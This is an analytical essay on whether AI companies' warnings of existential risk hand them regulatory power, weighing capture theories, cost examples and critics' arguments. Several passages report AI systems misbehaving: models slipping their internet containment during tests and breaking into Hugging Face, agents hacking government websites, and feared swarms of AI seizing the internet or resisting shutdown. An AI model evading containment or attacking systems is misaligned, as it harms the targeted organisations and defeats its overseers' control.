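# Do existential-risk warnings shift regulatory authority toward AI developers?

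## What would it mean for warnings to move regulatory authority to AI developers?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had begun to speed up its own development, that this could outrun people's ability to control it, and that within six to twelve months a swarm of misbehaving AI programs might be capable of taking over the entire internet. He also set out how companies and governments should respond, and the heads of rival companies publicly backed him. On 30 November, Amodei outlined principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

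In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, an Associated Press reporter asked of the companies, "What do they have to gain?" Experts and former government evaluators told the reporter that the companies appeared to want public favour and a chance to set their own safety rules. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which means steering rules or regulators toward the interest of the regulated industry and away from the public's. Whether warnings of catastrophe have that effect is partly a factual question, but investigating it requires first specifying what would have to happen.

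### The warnings and the people who give them

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's control over its own future. An existential-risk warning is a public statement, by anyone, that AI could cause such an outcome. A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Under these definitions, a permanent loss of control over AI that keeps improving itself would count as existential, but a takeover of the internet, which Amodei thought might cost hundreds of billions of dollars, would not by itself.

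The best-known warnings came in two bursts, with a series of accidents just before the later one:

- 22 March 2023: Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.
- 30 May 2023: Scientists and company heads signed a single sentence, which began: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It put that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. On the same day a journalist asked, in the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), whether this was a marketing ploy.
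- July 2026: During internal security tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as the developer recounted in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.
- September 2026: The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Amodei's essay followed on 12 September, and Altman agreed within hours. On 29 September the leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

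Developers were the source of only some of this. The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit, and the signatories of its letter wanted authority to move away from the companies. Decisions about such systems, they wrote, "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", and they asked for new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI. (Even they wanted the laboratories to write shared safety protocols together with independent experts, which would have left developers a part in setting standards.)

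The signatories of the extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, include Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two university scientists whose work underlies modern AI, and Ted Lieu, a sitting US congressman. Leaders from Meta, another large company, had not signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

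In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half of them saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. He also lists people who made sacrifices to leave the industry. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company, even though this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

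The line between insiders and outsiders is less clear than such lists suggest. Hinton worked at Google until 2023, and Coxon was largely reporting what his colleagues believed. In a post that TheWrap quoted, he wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of ...". Alexander's evidence is still good evidence that the worry did not begin as a corporate invention. But it concerns only motive, and authority could shift even if the warnings are sincere. An honest scientist could persuade a government that the danger is grave and the machines are hard to understand, and the government could conclude that it should leave them to the people who built them.

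### Four powers

"Regulatory authority" covers four separate powers: to set standards, to test products against them, to verify that companies comply, and to stop or punish those that do not. The United States divides these powers when it regulates medicines. The Food and Drug Administration decides what evidence of safety and benefit a new drug needs, and the manufacturer pays for and runs most of the trials. Government inspectors visit trial sites and factories, and the agency can refuse to approve the drug or withdraw its approval later. The company does the testing, but the agency specifies the tests and can reject the drug, so few people would call this self-regulation, an arrangement in which companies write, check and enforce their own rules.

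With AI, too, knowing who ran a test does little to show who holds regulatory authority. Andrew Strait, who recently left the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, told the Associated Press that AI has no universal standards for safety testing, unlike restaurants, finance or aviation. American government bodies do examine some models, but TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), a summary by a public-affairs broadcaster, describes a voluntary partnership in which developers let intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, told the Associated Press that the companies were not asking for more oversight from that centre, and were instead promising to create their own auditing parameters and choose their own evaluators. Outsiders would then run the tests, but the developer would still decide what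 counts as passing.

Some parts of regulatory authority can therefore move to developers while others move to government. A law might give a state agency the right to block a dangerous model but let the developer define "dangerous". Anyone asking whether companies "regulate themselves" has to ask about each of the four parts separately.

### Competence and independence

People will accept an overseer only if they find it credible, meaning they believe it is competent enough to find a problem and independent enough to report it and act on it. For medicines, one agency can have both qualities, because the law requires manufacturers to hand over their data and the state employs scientists to read them.

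Frontier AI often separates expertise from independence, because much of the expertise sits inside the companies, along with the material an outside expert would need. When OpenAI published its account of the July break-in, two outside research firms published their own reports, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, still noted matters that OpenAI had not disclosed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, afterwards said that thorough investigators would need to run the models involved and reproduce the behaviour, see complete transcripts or the environments in which the models worked, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*). The developer controls all of these. Unless a law compels access, outside investigators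 need the developer's permission to become competent, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with it.

It is unclear how much that dependence distorts judgment. Stosz himself asked whether companies would grant access without compromising evaluators' independence and credibility. He now faces that problem at Transluce, an evaluation laboratory that has tested systems with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Yet Transluce revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had hacked American and Australian government websites. This suggests that evaluators can work with a developer and still publish findings that embarrass it, though one disclosure does not prove independence.

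A warning of catastrophe makes this problem more serious, because the greater the danger, the more important it is for a government to have overseers who understand the systems but don't answer to the companies.

### Four steps from a warning to an advantage

The claim that warnings shift authority to developers, and that developers benefit from it, depends on four steps. The warning must attract attention, and it must give developers credibility as the experts the situation needs. Governments must then delegate powers to them, and the developers must gain an advantage from those powers. If each step had a 70% chance of happening, given the earlier ones, there would be about a 24% chance of all four happening.

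| Step | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Officials and the public spend more time on AI catastrophe after a warning | Interest does not rise, or fades before anyone writes a rule |
| Credibility | People who hear a warning trust developers more as overseers, or officials consult them more | Hearers trust developers less, or turn to state agencies and independent scientists |
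| Delegation | Laws or agreements let developers write standards, pick testers or judge their own compliance | Governments take those powers, or give them to bodies that developers do not choose |
| Advantage | Developers gain market share, lighter duties or protection from rivals through those powers | The rules cost them more than they cost their rivals, or bring them nothing |

The warnings of 2023 may have put existential risk on the policy agenda, but they did not keep it there. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a sceptical commentary from Brookings, a think tank that counts Meta among its donors, observes that AI safety was a focus of international conferences in 2023 and 2024, but that policymakers had moved away from existential risk by the 2025 Paris summit.

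A warning could raise or lower a developer's credibility, because a developer that warns about its own product also admits to a failing. Senator Bernie Sanders said that the leaders of the major companies publicly acknowledge that they do not fully understand the technology, and he concluded that society should not let them continue. With Representative Greg Casar, he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and to pause the development of advanced models until a federal regulator sets safety rules. Sanders was already a critic of large corporations, so his reaction is weak evidence of how an undecided official would respond. It does show that people who hear a developer's warning don't automatically conclude that the developer should be in charge.

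Developers can hold regulatory powers because a government delegated them or because it never took them, so their holding those powers doesn't show that the government delegated them. Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, VandeHei and Allen found "no new laws, no real enforcement". But the warning had not persuaded President Trump. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "hoax" that helps China and turned down the proposed slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". If developers keep their powers because the president does not believe them, the outcome resembles the one critics predict, but it doesn't come about in the way they describe. A critic could answer that voluntary promises make it easier for a reluctant government to do nothing. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but a different one, because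 it doesn't require any official to trust the companies.

Finally, a developer can benefit from its warnings without gaining any regulatory authority. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Anthropic has confidentially submitted a draft of the filing that precedes a public sale of shares. If investors pay more for a company because it looks cautious, or because its product sounds frighteningly powerful, the company gains but no regulatory power changes hands. That would support the charge that the warnings are marketing, which people often confuse with the charge of regulatory capture.

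### Compared with what?

Each step is a causal claim, so testing it requires comparing the present with what would have happened without the warnings. Frontier developers largely set and judged their own safety tests before anyone signed the letter or the statement of 2023, so finding them still doing so in 2026 does not show that authority shifted.

The same law can count as a shift toward developers or away from them, depending on what the government would have done without the warnings. Suppose a government takes over testing and verification and leaves standards and penalties to the companies. The warnings moved authority toward developers if the government would otherwise have taken all four powers, and away from them if it would otherwise have done nothing. Kokotajlo believes something like the first case. He told the Associated Press that the companies' talk serves to "dissipate and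 redirect" a political will that had already built up. Amodei's stated aims fit the second, since by November he was suggesting that government should be able to block the training or release of a model. Both accounts depend on what would have happened without the warnings, which nobody can observe.

Researchers can indirectly test parts of the claim that warnings move regulatory authority to AI developers. They can show a warning to some people and not to others, then compare whom each group trusts. They can also compare what developers asked for with what legislators were already planning, or compare places where the warnings had more or less influence. None of these methods can show what would have happened without the warnings, and the trust experiment tests only whether warnings make developers more credible, not whether that credibility gives them regulatory authority.

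The comparison also depends on which warnings one imagines removed. Without the companies' own warnings, Hinton, Bengio and Coxon would still have spoken, and OpenAI's models would still have broken into Hugging Face. Amodei gave that break-in as one of his two reasons for writing his essay. A legislator who read about the incident in August had grounds to act before the essay existed, so it is hard to attribute the legislator's later actions to the essay.

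## How could a warning strengthen the company that gives it?

Economists and legal scholars have described several ways public alarm about a product can help the firm that makes it. Most of them were writing about railways, banks and bars rather than AI.

### Rules that keep rivals out

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually seek out the regulation that applies to them, and that it mainly benefits them. He began with a government's power to coerce, which even the largest company lacks. A government can stop a company's potential competitor from opening for business by requiring a licence and refusing to grant it.

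Stigler asked why the American oil industry had obtained quotas on imported oil instead of asking for money. The quotas cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, while the industry would have been just as satisfied with $2.5 billion in cash. He answered that refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer it attracted. He concluded that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

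He had many examples. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938. Truck freight grew immensely after the war, yet the number of licensed interstate carriers in operation fell from about 20,800 in 1945 to 15,900 in 1959.

The truck weight limits of the early 1930s, which Stigler studied, are closer to a safety rule. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, limits were looser where the roads were better, as expected if legislators wanted to protect the roads. They were also looser where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and faced less competition from trucks. Both the public's interest and the railways' interest therefore shaped the limits.

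Stigler thought voters seldom stop such rules because each voter loses too little to justify the effort of learning about them. The industry has a lot at stake and can offer a political party votes and money. For AI, the equivalent would be a licence to train frontier models on terms that existing developers can easily meet and newcomers can't, which would create a barrier to entry.

An article in ProMarket lists five weaknesses in Stigler's paper, the first being that he "overclaims". His own results support this criticism. When he tested the theory on the licensing of occupations such as barbers and dentists, more than half of the statistical relationships he looked for were not significant. Politicians also don't always favour the biggest firms. The smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received 3.8%.

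According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman defends the more modest claim that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still weaken competition. Large drug companies are far better able than small innovators to pay for proof that a medicine works, and the American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the business. This version is more useful for AI because it allows that a safety rule can be worth having and also help the largest developers.

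### Bootleggers and Baptists

In Stigler's account, an industry could ask for its barrier quietly, without anyone giving a warning. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle, explains what a public cause adds. Yandle had reviewed proposed federal regulations from 1976, and he expected companies to welcome his objections to costly rules. But some of their representatives were afraid that he would succeed in getting rid of the rules.

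His name for the pattern comes from American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because legal sellers had to close for the day. Politicians could take money from the bootleggers and use the Baptists' moral argument as a respectable reason to vote for the laws.

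Yandle added in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that bootleggers care more about a rule's details than its principle. They would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but not a ban on drinking it. His example was the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required expensive scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, even those that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did interests tied to dirtier eastern coal, because western producers of low-sulphur coal had lost much of their advantage.

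R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. A frontier developer that wants fewer rivals would then be the bootlegger. The advocates' warnings can help the developer even if nobody lies and the two groups never meet. Scientists and campaigners persuade the public that the danger is grave, and legislators feel they have to pass something. The developer offers them a draft with details that suit it. The campaigners accept the draft because they prefer it to nothing, and they may later help to police it.

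A developer that gives the warning itself is both the Baptist, who makes the moral case for regulation, and the bootlegger, who profits from it. Yandle saw something similar in climate politics, where "the bootleggers show up in Baptist costumes". When oil-state members of Congress attacked the subsidy for corn ethanol, the corn growers' association began presenting ethanol as a remedy for global warming. But the corn growers were blaming somebody else's product. Yandle's closest parallel to an AI developer is Shell, which in 1998 left an industry group that opposed the Kyoto climate agreement. Shell was an oil company, but it also had natural gas to sell to countries that burned coal. An AI developer could likewise say that AI is dangerous and that its own AI is safer.

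One problem with the theory is that it fits almost any rule, since nearly every rule benefits some company. Yandle wrote of bootleggers and Baptists that "They are everywhere." But he also named more specific clues, including rules that require a particular technology rather than a result, set stricter limits for new firms than for old ones, or exempt whatever already exists. A law requiring every developer to run the tests that the largest laboratories already run would fit his description better than a law forbidding any developer to release a model that could help make a biological weapon.

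### Where officials get their picture of the danger

Developers can also influence a rule by influencing what officials believe. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes that capture often works through differences in expertise, movement of staff between government and industry, and power over the agenda, and doesn't have to involve corruption. Stigler's article is famous as an account of capture, but Carrigan and Coglianese point out in their chapter on it that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there. He described industries that sought out the rules they wanted, while later writers have paid more attention to honest officials who come to see things as the industry does.

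A warning can strengthen the company most directly by making officials depend on it for information. Once the company has warned them of a danger, officials need to know how large it is and how to detect it. Because the company holds most of the evidence, it can decide what to show them and which test to recommend, and officials who can't check what it tells them may write that test into a rule.

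In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson (2026) distinguishes two gaps in what officials know. They may lack technical skill, because agencies struggle to hire and keep specialists. Even with enough specialists, they would not know how a company's systems behave in use or how its managers weigh competing goals, because much of that knowledge is local and unwritten. Companies can then promote their own internal practices as "best practices", which competitors with fewer resources or differently designed systems will struggle to follow.

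Hiring helps a regulator that lacks expertise, but one that lacks information about a company's product needs a legal right of access to get it. Regulators depend on a company whenever it knows its product better than they do. A warning doesn't create this dependence, but it makes officials act sooner, perhaps before they have other sources. A developer reduces the dependence if it publishes the evidence behind its warning.

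The legal scholar James Kwak described a less deliberate route, cultural capture, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss. His subject was financial regulation in the years before the 2008 crash. He argued that regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they consider part of their own group, admire, or know socially. This can happen without anyone offering them a job or threatening to withhold information.

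A warning could add to that admiration. An executive who admits that his product may be catastrophic seems candid and aware of something most people have missed. An official who wants to be among those who understand may also adopt the executive's other opinions, including his view of which rules are practical. In interviews with researchers, some AI policy experts have named this kind of status as a channel of industry influence. Such influence is hard to prove in any single case because an official who agrees with an executive may simply have found the argument convincing.

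The wording of a warning can also influence which officials deal with the problem. If a company says that a future model may escape human control, the obvious people to consult are engineers who can test models, and many of them work for developers. If a union says that software has cut its members' pay, a labour inspector can compare payslips without knowing how the software works, and may already have the power to order repayment.

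Many harms are of the second type. Participants in the United Kingdom's 2023 AI summit listed several in CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023): software that affects workers' pay, automated decisions about social benefits, and biometric systems in migration and schools. Labour, welfare and privacy authorities could act on those. The word "safety" may not even cover such harms. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find that counting all research aimed at reducing harm from AI as AI safety conflicts with how people in the field think and talk.

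Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* argues that activists who accept this framing may be able to demand only audits, evaluations and risk mitigation, and lose the chance to challenge how companies obtain data and labour. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that the evaluations companies develop, and their methods of aligning AI with human intentions, also serve as means of legal influence. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face went further in Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* She worried that even a focus on risks helps corporations at people's expense, and wanted regulation to "focus on people, not technology".

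These critics have a point about who gets to take part in decisions, but some of the danger is technical. A labour inspector can't tell whether a model would resist an attempt to shut it down, so it makes sense to give that question to engineers. This becomes capture only if the engineers answer to the developer, or if governments use the technical problem as a reason to take work away from the other authorities.

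### Metcalf's case for caution

In *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues that AI safety has enormous potential for regulatory capture because the technology changes fast, companies know much more about it than regulators do, a few companies hold most of the resources, and the stakes are high. He regards regulatory capture as a way for powerful organisations to enrich themselves unjustly. He also notes that surveys find between 62% and 79% of the public in favour of regulating AI, which gives politicians a reason to pass something in the name of safety even if few voters will read it.

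Metcalf expects captured rules to entrench the leading companies and create unfair barriers for smaller developers. The public would have fewer products to choose from and might not be safer. He thinks the process of writing the rules matters as much as their purpose, but he doesn't conclude that governments should leave AI alone.

He also reviews several proposals for preventing capture and finds them insufficient or poorly developed. One well-known idea, a "regulatory market" in which many private regulators have overlapping responsibilities, shows why he may be right. *Both eyes open* (2023) argues that such a market is more likely to stay independent than a single public regulator. But it also acknowledges that companies might reward private regulators for approving their systems, that a captured scheme could be worse than none because it would falsely reassure people, and that its mathematical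 model leaves out capture.

Dickinson's remedy is to write as few special rules for AI as possible and let courts apply the ordinary law on fraud, contracts and injuries. Developers would then have no new agency to influence. This approach suits harms that money can compensate, but courts mostly act after the damage is done, and nobody could sue over human extinction.

Metcalf shows that AI regulation is vulnerable to capture, but doesn't show that capture has happened. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), AIAL, a group that studies corporate influence over AI, examined 100 articles and found 249 cases that fit its patterns of capture. It chose articles published around the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and three international summits, when companies had unusually good reasons to lobby. The count illustrates how many methods companies use, but it can't show how often those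 methods change a law.

### A hypothetical compliance cost

The claim that safety rules protect large developers often rests on the cost of compliance. An example with hypothetical firms and figures shows when the claim is true. Suppose a law requires tests, audits and reports that cost every AI developer $10 million a year, whatever its size.

| Hypothetical firm | Yearly revenue | Share of revenue if every firm pays | Share if firms below $500 million are exempt |
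|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $60 billion | about 0.02% | about 0.02% |
| Medium | $600 million | about 1.7% | about 1.7% |
| Small | $50 million | 20% | nothing |

If every firm pays the $10 million, the small firm loses a fifth of its revenue and may have to close. The large firm will barely notice, and it could come out ahead if the rule keeps away a rival that would have reduced its profit by $60 million a year.

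Legislators can exempt firms with revenue below $500 million, and some AI laws already use revenue thresholds. The small firm would then pay nothing, but the medium firm would still pay about 1.7% of its revenue, a hundred times the large firm's share, and it may be a more serious competitor than the small one. A firm just below the threshold would also have a reason to stay there. If its revenue grew from $499 million to $501 million, it would take in $2 million more but owe $10 million.

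A cost proportional to revenue would avoid both problems, as would public funding for the tests. Exempting small firms has a different weakness if the aim is to prevent catastrophe, because a small firm might build a dangerous model. The cost may also be unequal to begin with. If the law requires what the large firm already does, that firm pays almost nothing extra, while its rivals pay the full $10 million.

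Whether a safety rule shuts out rivals depends on its design. We can infer little about the rule's effect on competition from the extinction warning used to justify it unless we also know who pays, how much, and for what.

### What a warning can cost the company

Stigler described the state as "a potential resource or threat to every industry", and the discussion so far has covered only the resource. He accepted that some rules plainly hurt the industries they govern, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but he thought these were exceptions. Few industries, however, have announced that their product might kill everyone, and a company that does so gives people reasons to sue it, ban its product, take it over or stop trusting it.

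Lawsuits are the most immediate of these dangers. Suppose a developer's model shuts down a hospital network and patients die. To win a negligence claim, their families would generally have to show that the developer could have foreseen this kind of harm and failed to take reasonable care. If the developer's chief executive had predicted such attacks in an essay, the harm would look foreseeable. The company's lawyers could answer that the essay shows the company took the danger seriously, but they would still have to explain to a jury why it kept selling the product.

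A warning can also persuade people that nobody should build the product. Senator Sanders drew roughly that conclusion about superintelligence. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a team of three at the campaign group ControlAI used the threat of extinction to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures. Such support is far short of a law, but it shows that independent campaigners can use the same warning as developers to press their own demands.

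Other technologies have also faced public alarm. In *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)*, Goanta, Aletras and colleagues (2023) recall that critics attacked in-vitro fertilisation as inhumane in the 1970s and 1980s, and that genetically modified crops caused what some scholars call a moral panic in the 2000s. Both technologies are now in ordinary use, partly because regulators supported the science. These cases suggest that alarm can bring an industry a period of hostility, but that the industry can survive it. Goanta and her colleagues also worry about regulatory capture, which they expect from prominent academics as well as companies.

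A government that believes a technology threatens the whole country may decide to own it. Private companies had helped to build the atomic bomb, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US federal government ownership of nuclear material and the plants that made it. Private firms could not own reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954. Companies still ran many of the plants under contract, so they kept some of the business but lost control over what to build. The heads of AI companies who signed the 2023 statement that ranked AI with nuclear war were inviting a comparison with atomic energy.

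Public distrust can also hurt developers, though more slowly. R Street cites a Pew poll in which 57% of Americans rated the risks of AI to society as high, while 25% said the same of its benefits. People who think this way may buy fewer AI products, refuse to work for AI companies, or oppose a politician who wants to let developers oversee themselves. The poll doesn't show that developers' warnings caused these opinions, and someone who fears AI might still think its makers are the only people able to control it.

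A barrier to entry created by a warning would also help every large developer, including those that said nothing, while the legal risk falls mainly on the developer that gave the warning, since its own words are most likely to come up in lawsuits against it. Stigler would have recognised a free-rider problem, in which each firm prefers to let another take the risk for something that benefits them all. A purely self-interested developer should leave the warnings to scientists and campaigners. One that warns about its own product is either less calculating than the theory assumes or expects something its silent rivals won't get, such as a reputation for being careful or an invitation to help draft the rules.

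Fear of lawsuits could lead a developer to ask for regulation. Yandle noticed that polluting industries had good reason to prefer national environmental laws to lawsuits. Judges were unpredictable and did shut polluters down, whereas uniform federal standards were easier to plan for and harder on newcomers. AI developers may reason the same way. If they do, they would gain much less from a law that adds safety duties and leaves people's right to sue in place than from one that protects them from lawsuits in exchange for those duties.

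## What do sceptics say the companies are doing, and do their arguments hold?

Sceptics disagree about what AI companies hope to gain from warning of catastrophe, and even about whether AI is dangerous. The table sets out five of their arguments.

| Critics | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Critical scholars and civil-society groups | Legislators were preparing rules on harms that AI already causes. Those rules threatened profits. Talk of extinction makes present harms look small and AI's builders look indispensable. | The warnings displace regulation. |
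| Open-source and free-market critics | Safety rules weigh more heavily on small companies than on large ones. Alarm makes such rules easier to pass. | The warnings close the market. |
| Antitrust critics | Competition is ruining the leading companies. The law forbids them to agree to stop competing. A threat to humanity could justify an exception. | The warnings give cover to a cartel. |
| Investment analysts | The companies need investors' money. Investors like a company that looks careful and a product that looks powerful. | The warnings are a sales pitch. |
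| Some safety campaigners | The danger is real. Public alarm has made strong laws possible for a time. Companies meet the alarm with promises and proposals of their own. | The companies are wasting the chance to act. |

Critics who say that warnings displace regulation are thinking mainly of Europe in 2023, while free-market critics, who say that warnings produce too much regulation, are mostly worried about the United States in 2026. The two claims would be hard to reconcile if they were about the same place and time.

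### The comparison with tobacco

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) says he thinks AI executives direct attention to disasters that haven't happened yet. He contrasts this with the method of the American cigarette companies. The heads of several of them met in December 1953 and decided to respond to the evidence against smoking by asking for more evidence, and he says other industries copied them.

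As evidence, Kayser-Bril notes that neither the US government in 2016 nor the European Commission in 2021 listed the collapse of society when writing about the risks of AI. In September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, she pushed to weaken much of the European Union's AI Act. He doubts that executives planned this in secret and thinks it more likely that they noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

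The sequence fits his account, but von der Leyen could have wanted a weaker law for other reasons, such as helping European companies compete. The AI Act also became law in 2024. The claim that talk of extinction takes attention from present harms needs its own evidence.

Kayser-Bril also points out that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of an accident, which he takes as a sign of how new the AI companies' strategy is. It could equally be a sign that the strategy is bad, since nuclear companies also wanted favourable rules and evidently didn't expect to get them by warning of accidents.

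The tobacco comparison is more convincing on the narrower point of legal risk. A cigarette company that admitted its product caused cancer would have been admitting to harm it had already done to people who could sue. An AI company that says a future model might escape control admits nothing about the model it sells today, so its warning carries some legal risk, but less than a confession would.

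### Closing the market

According to the Los Angeles Times, David Sacks attributes the calls for a slowdown to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He has also accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues driving licences in many American states (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*). The AI scientists Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun and the investor Marc Andreessen have likewise argued that alarm would close the market. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence has made AI less transparent and more consolidated.

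The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* applies the argument to Amodei's proposals, which it says a start-up with ten employees could not meet. Whether it could depends on whom the law exempts and who pays for compliance.

The American Conservative's *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!* says that from 1938 to 1978, established airlines warned that competition would make planes fall out of the sky. Congress then let new airlines in, fares fell, and fatal crashes became much rarer. But in 1978 Congress ended government control only of fares and routes, and the Federal Aviation Administration went on certifying aircraft and inspecting airlines. The example therefore shows that a government can remove a barrier to entry while keeping strict safety rules. This is close to Kahn's reply to Sacks that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

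The same article gives the better example of Philip Morris, which held about half of the American cigarette market and lobbied for a tobacco law that banned free samples, billboards and branded merchandise. A new brand might have used all of these to win customers. A dominant company can evidently support a public-health law and profit from its restrictions.

The dispute is hardest to settle for open models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* accuses both safety campaigners and companies like Anthropic of declaring war on independent developers. A developer can't recall an open model once people have copied it, or see what they do with it. A law that required developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model would in practice forbid them to release it openly. Anthropic would benefit from such a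 law even if nobody had written it for that purpose. Whether the law was justified would depend on how dangerous the models are, which the argument about competition leaves out.

Critics of the warnings have interests too. Alexander notes that LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) says that industry insiders and political groups are promoting much of the hostility to people who warn about AI, though he concedes that well-funded groups are also spreading the warnings.

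### Permission to stop competing

In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, the technology columnist Doctorow (2026) begins by pointing out that customers can switch chatbots at almost no cost. He says scores of OpenAI's best customers moved to Anthropic's Claude after a major update. Every maker of AI gadgets he asked at a Las Vegas trade fair said they could change suppliers with a click. A company that spends billions on a better model therefore keeps its lead only until a rival does the same.

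The companies could escape by agreeing not to compete, but antitrust law forbids this. Chinese developers would also keep competing, with open models that Doctorow says are only four months behind. So the American companies would need the government to allow their agreement and protect them from Chinese competition, and fear of superintelligence might persuade it to do so.

Suppose two companies each spend $100 billion a year on new models, and each only cancels out the other's progress. If they agreed to cut their spending to $60 billion each, they would keep the same customers and save $40 billion each. But the agreement would also give safety researchers more time, so we can't tell from the savings alone why anyone proposed it.

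Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, begins from similar premises. He thinks the leading companies are probably unprofitable, despite having raised hundreds of billions of dollars, and notes that OpenAI had just cut its prices. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has also warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create a "moat" against competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The commission enforces competition law and is now investigating several AI companies.

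ProMarket's *Big Tech* reports that the industry has asked for an antitrust exemption so that it can coordinate its self-regulation, so at least one part of this argument is more than speculation. The exemption's effect would depend on its terms. Companies allowed only to share accident reports and agree on tests would still compete on price and quality, but customers would lose some of that competition if companies could agree on when to release new models.

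A government could also set the pace. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes Amodei writing in September that the most effective method would be regulation covering every American frontier company. Companies don't form a cartel by obeying a legal limit, although the limit might still protect them from newcomers.

Doctorow and Stoller also need it to be true that the leading companies would earn more in a slower race. That is uncertain. Kahn reported in August that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, and a company growing that fast may have more to lose from a slowdown than it would save on computers. (Revenue isn't profit, however, and Stoller's doubts are about profit.)

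### The pitch to investors

Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggested in June that the world might benefit from slower AI development, days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public. Critics call this "doom marketing". Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the companies' caution seemed meant to win over investors. "It's genius and they're all going to make a lot of money," he said. He also said that companies that look like the safest bet can attract chipmakers and other partners, leaving less for smaller rivals.

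Anthropic went public on 19 November at a value of about $2 trillion, up from $965 billion in June. The increase is weak evidence for the sales-pitch theory, because the company's fast-rising revenue also gave investors reason to value it more highly. The theory fits OpenAI less well. On the day Amodei's September essay appeared, Altman said that OpenAI would be "ill-advised" to go public then.

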